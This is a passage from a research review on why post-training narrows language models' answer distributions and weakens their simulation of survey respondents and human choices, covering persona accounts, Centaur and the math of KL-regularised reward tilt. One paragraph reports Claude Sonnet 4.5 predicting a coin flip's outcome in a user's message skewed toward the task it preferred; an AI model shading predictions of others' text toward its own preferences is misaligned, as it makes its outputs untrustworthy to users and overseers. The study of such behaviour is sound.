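Each simulated person's answers had almost no variation. Jang and colleagues repeated each of 100 person-question combinations 50 times, and in 57 of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A real individual might be that consistent too, but a description with six attributes fits many people, and they do not all agree. If 60% of such people would choose "agree" and the model always does, adding more personas of the same kind will not recover the other 40%.

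Jang and colleagues partly repaired this by varying the prompt. In each call they chose at random among four orders of the answer options, three wordings of the question and three ways of presenting the persona. The average distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost all the improvement came from varying the order and the wording, while random changes to spaces and punctuation did very little.

When a model's answers are this concentrated, almost any added variety will reduce the error, so the improvement could be mere noise. Simply splitting the answers evenly also scored 0.36 on Meister and colleagues' questions. But two other results suggest that some of the added variety was real information. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, although only 25 questions had enough data for this test. In two Qwen models, the pooled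 answers also moved toward the distribution the same model gave when asked for percentages, and ended up closer to it than to an even split. One would expect this if both methods draw on the same information.

Describing is not always more accurate than sampling. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when describing. Centaur-70B, which researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, was more accurate when sampled, ranking second among the models by that method and last when asked to describe. Training on individual choices can evidently preserve good sampling while leaving a model poor at stating percentages, so ordinary assistants probably describe better than they sample because of what developers train them to do.

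### One character playing everyone

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one explanation for the split. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text from many people, real and fictional. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

Grief-Albert and colleagues apply the idea to surveys, which Marks and colleagues do not discuss. When someone asks a post-trained model to answer as a retired farmer, the Assistant plays the farmer. The same character therefore plays every simulated respondent, which may reduce the variety of their answers. A base model can continue the farmer's interview without the Assistant as an intermediary. The account also explains why post-trained models can still describe public opinion, since a helpful assistant would give accurate figures.

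A simpler explanation is that post-training lowers the entropy of a model's answers and no character is involved. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from survey results. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly double the real differences between groups. This could come from an assistant relying on stereotypes, but lowering the entropy alone has the same effect. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. Squaring the odds in each group lowers the entropy and changes these figures to 69% and 31%, so the difference grows from 20 points to 38.

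The explanations do differ on where the narrowing should occur. If it comes from the Assistant, it should be strongest where the Assistant is speaking and weak elsewhere, whereas a general loss of entropy should affect all text. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models often write like base models outside a dialogue. Without the usual chat formatting, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as a line in a programming file and continued the file.

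They also report an exception, an experiment in which the model continued a user's message announcing the result of a coin flip. Heads meant that the assistant would get a task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, including ones with heads and tails swapped, it favored whichever result led to the preferred task, while its base model stayed near 50/50. A loss of entropy could skew the predictions toward one result, but it would not explain why the skew follows the Assistant's preferences. The persona account fits better, though only if the Assistant's traits can affect how the model predicts someone else's text.

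That allowance makes the account harder to test by changing the prompt. When Jang and colleagues gave the post-trained Qwen2.5 a plain question-and-answer format without the chat template, its average distance from stated targets fell from 0.54 to 0.46. The base model's distance was 0.20, so removing the template undid only about a quarter of the increase seen after post-training. The narrowing may have little to do with the Assistant, or the Assistant may still be present without the template.

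Researchers can look for the Assistant inside the network instead. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They compared the model replying as itself, playing one of four roles, and writing a story about a character. On average, features behind the Assistant's habits, such as offering help, were active in 57% of the role-played replies but in at most about 2% of the stories. One feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in nearly every reply in all four roles, including that of a dog.

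So the Assistant seems to remain present during role-play, as the persona account requires. But a story has no user to comfort, which may explain part of the contrast. Danilov and colleagues also did not measure how varied the answers were. A more decisive experiment would suppress these features while the model answers a survey as many different people. If the Assistant persona is narrowing the answers, they should become more varied and match the real groups better. If post-training has instead sharpened every distribution, suppressing the features should do little, and a well-chosen temperature should work better.

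### Stated targets and real people

An obvious objection to the stated-target tests is that they do not require the model to predict people. A distance of 0.03 shows only that the model can copy percentages from the prompt. The sampling half of the test is just as artificial, because a respondent who favors a policy does not consult a stated probability before saying so.

The instruction can cause part of the failure. Without it, GPT-4o's gap between A and B was 6.5 nats. Asking for a 70/30 split widened the gap to 14.75 nats. The model apparently treated the larger percentage as a hint about which answer to give, and became more certain of it. This is a defect in a model that has to act at random, but it is weak evidence of how the model would answer if it weren't told the odds.

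The survey results do not have this weakness, so they are better evidence that knowledge about people survives, but they also show its limits. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess how various groups had answered, and the workers' average distance was 0.250. When GPT-4 described the distribution for the same questions, its distance was 0.204, which is better than the workers' but not by a wide margin.

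Some of that accuracy may also come from memory. Pew publishes its results, so a model may have seen the percentages for a question, or for a similar one, during pretraining. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions may be less accurate for populations outside the training data. Researchers would most want a prediction when no survey exists, but the paper also acknowledges that nobody can check the descriptions in advance in that case.

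The word "survives" also implies a comparison with the base model. Meister and colleagues tested no base models, and Jang and colleagues tested them only with stated targets. In that setting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could already write lists with roughly the right proportions. For surveys, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models generally describe opinion slightly better than their base versions.

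### Simulations that need single answers

The other objection is that the knowledge may be of little use even if it survives. In a simulated town or market, each agent's action changes what the others face next, so a single description of the population cannot replace those actions. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model guards four servers and can inspect one at a time, while an attacker learns its habits. The model's best strategy is to select each server with equal probability, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. The prompt told the models to do this, but an attacker who always chose the least-inspected server would still have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

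For a problem this simple, the model can give the probabilities and an ordinary random-number generator can make the choice. Meister and colleagues recommend this for models that describe a distribution much better than they sample from it. It could also work in a longer experiment if the model gives new probabilities after every event, which requires a call for each decision. It helps little when the answer is a paragraph or a conversation, because the model cannot list every possible reply with its probability.

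Drawing each answer separately from accurate percentages also loses the connections between one person's answers. Suppose half of a population favors both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half favors neither. Drawing the two answers separately would produce a population in which a quarter want the taxes without the spending and another quarter want the spending without the taxes. Both totals would be right, but half of the simulated people would hold a combination of views that nobody in the real population holds. To avoid this, the model has to give probabilities for the second answer that depend on the first, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of questions.

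Training can restore some of the lost ability directly. Arabi and colleagues had their small Qwen model answer the same prompt 64 times. They rewarded each answer by twice the difference between its target share and its share among the other 63 answers, so the reward was positive for answers that came up too rarely and negative for those that came up too often. The training prompts described urns of colored balls or gave the results of opinion surveys in different countries. On new prompts of the same kinds, the training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show.

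The training also removed 56% to 69% of the error when the prompts no longer stated the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country. Because practice at following stated distributions carried over to these cases, the stated-target tests are more relevant to prediction than the first objection allows. Part of the gain may have come from learning about the survey itself, since the training prompts included its results for other questions. But Arabi and colleagues' training runs took only one to three hours on a single processor, which is little time to teach a model about world opinion. It seems more likely that much of the information was already in the network.

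Two of their findings limit how far this supports Jang and colleagues. The untrained model could usually identify the right type of distribution and its parameters, but the probabilities it listed for each outcome were as inaccurate as its draws. Even the ability to describe a distribution is therefore incomplete in a model this small. The survey training that restored the spread of the model's answers also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by about two points.

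## The view that the loss depends on what the training rewards

Further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. Arabi and colleagues' small Qwen model became more accurate when they rewarded it for spreading its answers in the right proportions. This suggests a third view, that post-training harms prediction only because it rewards something else. Binz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the harm is a basic limit of post-training or a shortcoming of current methods. They tested Centaur, a language model that many of them had trained on records of psychology experiments.

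### Matching people and agreeing with them

Models trained on the same answers to the 70/30 question can predict different splits, depending on the training objective. A model trained on individual answers with log loss learns to predict the human split, because that prediction minimizes its expected loss.

Now suppose that a developer rewards agreement instead, and that the model gives A a probability of q. The model picks an answer, the developer draws a person at random, and the model gets one point if the two answers match. Its expected reward is

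0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which keeps rising until q reaches 100%. A model that matches the population agrees with a random person 58% of the time, while one that always answers A agrees 70% of the time. Nobody has decided that A is the better answer, and the reward comes entirely from real people, but the best strategy is never to answer B. A KL penalty would keep some probability on B. But if the model started at 70/30, any finite penalty would still leave A above 70%.

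Reinforcement learning can also reward accurate proportions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025) on about 13,000 choices between gambles. An instruction-tuned Qwen model reasoned about each choice, then stated what percentage of people would take each gamble. Its reward was one minus the absolute error, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. On the 70/30 question, this reward is highest when the model states 70%. If the same formula compared the stated percentage with one random person's choice, counted as 0% or 100%, the expected reward would again be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at 100%. Zhu and colleagues found that the training led the model to reason in ways that improved its predictions.

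### How Centaur learned to predict choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by training the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101. This dataset contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory and learning. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, any feedback and every response.

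The researchers trained the model with ordinary log loss on only the participants' responses, so it read the rest of the transcript without learning to predict it. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a low-rank adapter, a set of added weights equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Training took about five days on one processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The average log loss per response was 0.58 nats for Llama and 0.44 for Centaur, so the typical probability given to the actual response rose from 56% to 64%. Models that psychologists designed for particular tasks averaged 0.56 nats, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

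Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments that were not in its training data. On a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, the loss fell from 0.63 to 0.51. On a gambling task with three options, where the closest training tasks had two, it fell from 0.62 to 0.42. Binz and colleagues left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data, and on one of these the loss fell from 1.92 to 1.65.

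These tests give the model a real person's earlier choices before each prediction. In a harder test, the researchers had Centaur play through whole experiments on its own. One was the two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. Some people repeat choices that were rewarded, some plan ahead using the structure of the task, and others do both. Centaur's simulated players included all three kinds, so the training had not reduced them to one typical participant.

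The 2026 evaluation used Psych-201, a larger collection with many new experiments. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. Cohen's d is the difference in average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. The likely range is roughly 0.08 to 0.48, so Centaur's improvement is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. In the same paper, instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average effect size of 0.11.

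Some of Centaur's gain probably comes from learning the transcript format. In one experiment, participants choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. In Oh and Gobet's tables, Llama has a loss of 0.73 on this experiment, worse than the 0.69 from random guessing, and Centaur has a loss of 0.43. A model that starts out worse than chance can improve just by learning which responses the experiment allows. Psych-201 uses the same style of transcript, so this learning would carry over to new tasks. One could measure its effect by rescaling the probabilities so that the allowed responses add up to 1, as Shapira and colleagues did with their games, and checking how much of the gain remains.

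The gain depends on the kind of data. Oh and Gobet trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, and its average loss over 46 experiments fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Other developers trained Llama 3.1 models of the same size for general instruction-following or reasoning, and two of these, Hermes and Nemotron, had average losses of 0.98 and 1.43. These results are consistent with the view that the training objective matters more than further training itself.

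### Whether Centaur uses the task or only past choices

People often repeat their earlier choices, and critics suspected that Centaur used this pattern to predict many choices without using any information about the task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this by removing the instructions, replacing them with misleading ones, or removing everything except the choices. Centaur still generally predicted people better than the psychologists' models did. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu also found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they left little besides past choices.

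A commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* noted that each critique covered only four experiments and that Centaur still did best with the full prompt. The commentator still thought the critics had shifted the burden of proof. The article also points out that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success on new tasks.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test with three altered versions of the prompts. The first removed the instructions, the second replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points", and the third kept only the past choices and a list of allowed responses. The table shows Centaur's log loss in four of the experiments.

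| Experiment | Full prompt | No instructions | Details masked | Past choices only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product from expert ratings | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Two-step task | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| Columbia card task | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Iowa gambling task | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.39 |

How well past choices predict the next one depends on the task. They don't help predict which product someone will pick, because each pair of products comes with new ratings. In the two card tasks, past choices alone are enough to achieve most of Centaur's accuracy.

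Oh and Gobet report what share of a model's advantage over guessing remains after each change. Across 27 experiments and eight smaller models trained like Centaur, this share averaged 84% without the instructions, −12% with the details masked and −26% with only past choices. They conclude that past choices alone do not explain the models' accuracy.

These averages overstate the case because Centaur did far worse than guessing in a few experiments when its prompt was altered. In one learning task, its loss with the full prompt was 0.50 nats, only 0.19 better than guessing, and masking the details raised it to 2.07. In the median experiment, Centaur kept about 95% of its advantage over guessing without the instructions, about half with the details masked, and about a quarter with only past choices. A loss worse than guessing suggests that the altered prompt misled the model as well as depriving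 it of information. Measuring how much past choices can contribute would require training a separate model on them alone.

The critics therefore seem right that Centaur makes little use of instructions, and partly right about past choices. People repeat themselves, so a model that only has to predict can reasonably rely on their past choices. This reliance becomes a problem when a researcher wants to know how people would respond to different instructions, because a model that hardly uses instructions may predict the same behavior as before.

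O'Grady (2025) reports other complaints that Centaur, when run on its own, can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. Low log loss does not rule this out, because a model can predict a person's next response well when it sees that person's real earlier mistakes, yet make too few mistakes when it generates the whole session.

Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur explains the mind. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* values the collection of experiments but disputes the model's contribution to a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories, and propose using them to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment. These criticisms don't bear on whether training can improve prediction, because a model can predict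 well without being a theory.

### Smaller models and new experiments

Centaur's size matters little for experiments like the ones it trained on. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen base models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, saw its loss on held-out participants fall from 0.731 to 0.528 nats. The largest, with 14 billion, reached a loss only 0.019 nats lower. With a large enough adapter, the smallest Qwen model matched the loss that Oh and Gobet measured for Centaur.

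Size mattered much more on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 that none of the models had trained on. The eight Qwen and Llama models all improved on average, by about 0.08 to 0.12 nats, but only three of the fourteen trained models did better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model without such training. For a new kind of experiment, a large base model may be a better choice than a small specialized one.

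Some models even got worse on particular tasks, so training on human choices can evidently make a model worse at predicting other human choices. In the Stroop task, people name the color of a word's letters while ignoring the word's meaning. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's loss on this task rose from 0.28 to 0.63.

A more extreme example is Socrates, a pair of models that Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained on 2.9 million answers from social science experiments, along with descriptions of each participant's background. One version, trained with DPO on pairs that differed in the participant's described background, predicted individual answers more accurately than supervised training did. So even preference training can improve prediction if the preferred answer is the one a person would actually give. But on Centaur's experiments, Oh and Gobet measured average losses of 8.65 nats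 for the larger Socrates model and 15.07 for the smaller one, while the base models they tested at similar sizes scored below 1.

A loss of 8.65 nats means giving the actual response a probability of about 1 in 5,700. Most of these experiments offer only a few responses, so the models probably no longer gave much probability to any answer in that format. Oh and Gobet conclude that knowing how populations answer is no substitute for following one person's choices, and that training on one can interfere with the other. The format problem makes it hard to tell how much of the damage comes from this interference.

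### Training on survey answers

Survey results suit training on distributions because they show the share of people who gave each answer. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, describe work by Suh and colleagues (2025), who trained models on the answers that different groups gave to survey questions. With log loss, training on the shares has the same target as training on individual answers.

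Huang and colleagues tested a version of this approach that trains on one answer at a time. They used the European Social Survey's 21 questions about personal values, with 28,268 people in the training data. The models had to predict answers to new questions, answers from new countries, or both. They measured error as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Qwen3.5-9B, training reduced the error from 0.075 to 0.024 on new questions, from 0.084 to 0.014 in new countries, and from 0.078 to 0.038 when both were new. The model had therefore learned more than the percentages in its training data, although it predicted new countries better than new questions. With only 1,000 people in the training data, the error on new questions was 0.054.

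A model trained this way still answers each question separately, so it loses the connections between one person's answers. A model can learn those connections by answering the questions in order, with its earlier answers included in the input. Huang and colleagues found that this method usually made the percentages for individual questions less accurate.

Their solution uses two models. One predicts the percentages for each question, and the other generates complete questionnaires. The method then reweights the questionnaires, as little as possible, until their percentages match the first model's predictions. For example, suppose 50% of the generated people answer yes to both of two questions, 30% answer no to both, and 10% give each mixed combination, so 60% answer yes to each question. If the first model predicts 50%, the new weights produce about 40% who answer yes to both, 40% who answer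 no to both, and 10% for each mixed combination. This matches the prediction and keeps the association between the answers as strong as before.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on new questions in new countries. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to related questions correlate, and the last column shows how far alpha is, on average, from its value among real people.

| Method | Error on single questions | Error on sets of related questions | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
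|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| One question at a time | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Questions in sequence | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Two models combined | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

Training on separate answers halved the error on single questions but left most of the error in alpha. An objective that scores each answer separately does not reward the model for learning which answers come from the same person. The objective therefore has to include every feature of the population that the researcher cares about.

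Huang and colleagues also used simulated customers to choose a product's price and how many units to stock, then checked the choices against real survey answers. The model without survey training overestimated demand so much that about 880 units would have gone unsold for every 1,000 potential customers. The combined method had the highest estimated profit, but with only 97 people in the test, its lead over answering in sequence could easily be due to chance.

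### Whether one model can do both jobs

All of these models are specialists. Centaur's success shows that further training can improve prediction when prediction is the goal. But Centaur started as a base model and was never trained as an assistant, so its success is not evidence that a model can learn to help users and still predict people well.

Two studies measured what the specialists lose. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur did about as well as Llama on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and better on some of them. Oh and Gobet found larger losses in their smaller models. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell significantly in six of eight models, by 25 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model and 12 in the largest, while language skills barely changed. Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models have more capacity for both abilities, but the losses did not shrink steadily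 with size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 5 points and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 17.

These tests measure only part of what an assistant needs. A better experiment would train an assistant to predict people, then measure both how well it predicts them and how well it still follows instructions. Zhu and colleagues' gambling study did start with an assistant, but it focused on predicting choices rather than on preserving the assistant's other skills.

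Averaging the weights of two models might keep an assistant's skills while adding knowledge of how people behave. Oh and Gobet describe HumanLLM, a group of models that Lei and colleagues (2026) trained on posts and reviews from Reddit, Twitter, blogs and Amazon. Most of them started from instruction-tuned models, and after training, Lei and colleagues averaged each model's weights equally with those of its starting model. But an averaged model can be mediocre at both jobs, so one would need to compare it with each of the two models it combines, at the job that model does best.

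Centaur's adapter leaves Llama's own weights unchanged, so removing it restores the original model exactly. A developer could keep one adapter for assisting users and another for predicting people, and switch between them. This would be a simpler version of the system that Li and colleagues proposed, with separate models for acting and predicting, and it would avoid the conflict because no single set of weights would have to do both. Binz and colleagues want to find post-training methods that keep the base model's accuracy about people in the assistant itself, but they leave this to future work.

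## Whether the narrowing is built into preference training

If the harm depends on what post-training rewards, developers might prevent it by changing the reward or the penalty. The change that would help depends on what causes the narrowing. The target of preference training may be narrow, or the target may be broader and training may fail to reach it. Some narrowing may also happen earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

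### Deriving the reward tilt

The reward tilt follows from the training objective in a few lines. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability for an answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the distribution p that maximizes

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

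J = −β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression below p(y) is the tilted distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With p\* in the formula, the objective becomes

J = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*).

Z does not depend on p, so the only way to raise J is to bring the model closer to p\*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest only when the model matches p\* exactly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, gives the same proof. RLHF therefore trains the model to match a target distribution, which depends on the starting model, the reward and β.

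### The target as a Bayesian posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this target as the result of updating a belief. The starting model gives the prior probability of each answer, and the evidence is that the answer is a good one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of that evidence given the answer, then rescales. If we shift the rewards so that none is above zero, exp(r/β) lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that a judge would accept the answer.

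Suppose a base model expects 60% of people to answer a complaint bluntly and 40% to answer politely, and a judge would accept 10% of the blunt replies and 80% of the polite ones. Multiplying each share by its acceptance rate gives 0.06 and 0.32, which rescale to 16% blunt and 84% polite. Halving the penalty coefficient β squares the acceptance rates and leaves only 2% blunt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same effect, in which the model updates modestly on the evidence under a strong penalty and almost as if the evidence were certain under a weak one.

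The posterior is a sensible guide to what a good reply would be but a poor prediction of what people will say, for which the base model's 60/40 was right. The two coincide only in special cases, such as when a user asks what percentage of people would reply bluntly. A good answer is then an accurate one, so a reward for good answers gives no reason to distort it.

Anyone who knows the reward can undo the update. Dividing 16% by 0.1 and 84% by 0.8, then rescaling, gives 60/40 again. But we would also see 84% polite replies if the base model had already given them 84% probability and the judge had no preference. We cannot tell these cases apart from the post-trained probabilities alone. After a very strong tilt, even knowing the reward helps little in practice, because some probabilities become too small to measure.

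Korbak and colleagues see the KL penalty as protection against narrowing. Without it, the model that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With it, they argue, the model can keep much of its original fluency and variety. They also distinguish between choosing a bad training target and failing to reach a good one. Later researchers disagree about which of these causes the narrowing.

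### Mass-covering and mode-seeking divergences

One explanation for the narrowing is the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimizes KL(p ‖ p\*), usually called the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers. The forward KL, KL(p\* ‖ p), averages over answers drawn from the target.

When viewers rate a divisive film from 1 to 10, the target distribution might have two peaks, with 20% of viewers choosing 1, 20% choosing 2, 30% choosing 9 and 30% choosing 10. The table compares four possible predictions of this distribution.

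| Prediction | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Only 9 and 10, equally likely | 0.51 | Infinite |
| Only 1 and 2, equally likely | 0.92 | Infinite |
| All ten ratings equally likely | Infinite | 0.94 |
| The actual distribution | 0 | 0 |

Of the first three predictions, the reverse KL favors the one that covers only the larger peak and leaves out the 40% of viewers who hated the film, a behavior called "mode-seeking". The forward KL favors the flat prediction, which covers both peaks but also gives probability to ratings that nobody chose. This is called "mass-covering". *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general rule behind the first two rows. When a prediction exactly covers one of several separate peaks, its reverse KL is −ln of that peak's share, so the reverse KL is lowest for the largest peak.

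In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety in reasoning models to the reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation and uses an approximation to the forward KL in training instead.

But the last row of the table weakens this explanation, because a model that can represent the actual distribution scores best on both measures by matching it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual intuition comes from rigid models, such as a bell curve that has to fit two peaks, and need not apply to networks as flexible as language models.

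This reply seems right for questions with one-word answers, since a language model can easily give one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, but it is less convincing for long texts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model trained to produce only valid answers, in their original proportions, would have to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the text can branch. If the model cannot do this, a small β favors models whose answers are almost always valid, and the easiest way to achieve that is to repeat a few safe answers.

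### When the target has a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues think the main problem is the target itself. For any two answers A and B, the formula for p\* gives

ln[p\*(A) / p\*(B)] = ln[p₀(A) / p₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β.

The target's log-odds between two responses are the starting model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β, so when β is small, even a small difference in reward changes the odds enormously. With β at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), or about 10⁴³.

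*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero if it was above zero in the starting model, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer can have a nonzero probability and still never appear in practice, for example if it is 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival.

In another of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the starting model is about 6.7 times as likely to give answer A as answer B, but the reward is 0.75 for A and 1 for B. The two answers are equally likely in the target only if β is about 0.13. At 0.15, A is still slightly more likely. At 0.1, B is nearly twice as likely as A, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. The target can therefore have two peaks, but only if β suits the particular pair of answers, and a developer sets one β for the whole of training.

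In their other case, the answers have equal rewards, which is common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. The reward term is then zero, so the odds stay as they were in the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because training never makes a rare correct answer as common as the usual one. For predicting people, however, this is desirable, because if the base model's proportions match the population's, equal rewards preserve them.

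Training may not reach that target, however. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. At several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favored. Under the formula, equal rewards should never reverse the model's preference, so at least the runs that settled on 2 missed the target.

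Reinforcement learning can favor one of two equally correct answers. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for answering "1" or "2" and 0 for an invalid answer. If it answers "1" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and invalidly 20% of the time, its average reward is 0.8. In a basic version of reinforcement learning with one adjustable score per answer, each update changes an answer's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "1" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "2", so the score for "1" rises three times as fast. Luck in early sampling can decide which answer gets ahead.

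A KL penalty pulls the odds back toward their starting value, but only slightly if the penalty is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty only counteracts it.

To counter the narrowing, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of rare good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often, so a KL penalty does not make narrowing inevitable. But a predictor should aim for equal shares only if people are evenly divided. Someone who wants to predict people would keep the rewards equal, without the bonus for rarity, and find a training method that reaches the resulting target.

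The effect was also much weaker in open-ended writing. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests with a reward model, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard method and 3.88 with another, differences well within the standard errors of about 0.25. A collapse on a two-answer task does not show how much variety preference training typically removes.

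### Preference collapse

Raters often disagree, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard RLHF fails to reproduce this disagreement even with a perfect reward model. Without a KL penalty, the model would always give the majority's preferred answer, even if the majority were only 51%, as it would with a reward for agreement. A KL penalty prevents this but brings in the starting model's preferences.

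Under the standard assumption about how raters choose, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. With β equal to 1, the target's odds are therefore the starting model's odds times the raters' odds. If raters prefer A by 60 to 40 and the starting model gives A a probability of 90%, the target gives it 93%. If the starting model gives A only 10%, the target gives it 14%, although most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives an answer almost no probability and the trained model does the same, even though some raters like it.

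They found such lopsided starting points in practice. When they generated pairs of answers to the same prompt with Llama 2 7B, the model usually gave one answer an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Even for two answers of 200 tokens each, an average difference in log probability of 0.1 nats per token makes one almost 500 million times as likely as the other.

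Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, applied only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. Among those answers, the target distribution then depends only on the reward. In their main test on Llama 2 7B, this reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy would not help a model predict people, because it is meant to match what raters prefer to read rather than what people say. They treat the starting model's influence as a bias to remove, but that influence carries most of the information about what people say. Lopsided odds between two long texts are also not necessarily a mistake, since one wording may really be hundreds of millions of times rarer than another.

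Their formula still poses a problem for prediction. Suppose 60% of people hold opinion A, the base model gives A 60%, and raters prefer the answer they agree with. With β equal to 1, the target multiplies the base model's odds of 1.5 by 1.5, which gives A 69%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 ten times, and A gets 99%. The target exaggerates the majority even though the raters are perfectly representative and the reward model is perfectly accurate, because it counts the same opinions more than once.

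### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in the raters' choices. They argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters reward typical answers even when other answers are just as good. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability) + noise,

where α measures the raters' taste for the typical. Putting this into the reward tilt, and leaving out the noise, gives

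**new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)**

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent matters. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, which squares the odds between any two of these answers. Raising probabilities to a power is the same as lowering the temperature, so a temperature of 1 + α/β would undo this part of the change if α and β were known.

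To test for this taste, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, another base model. Both estimates were many standard errors above zero.

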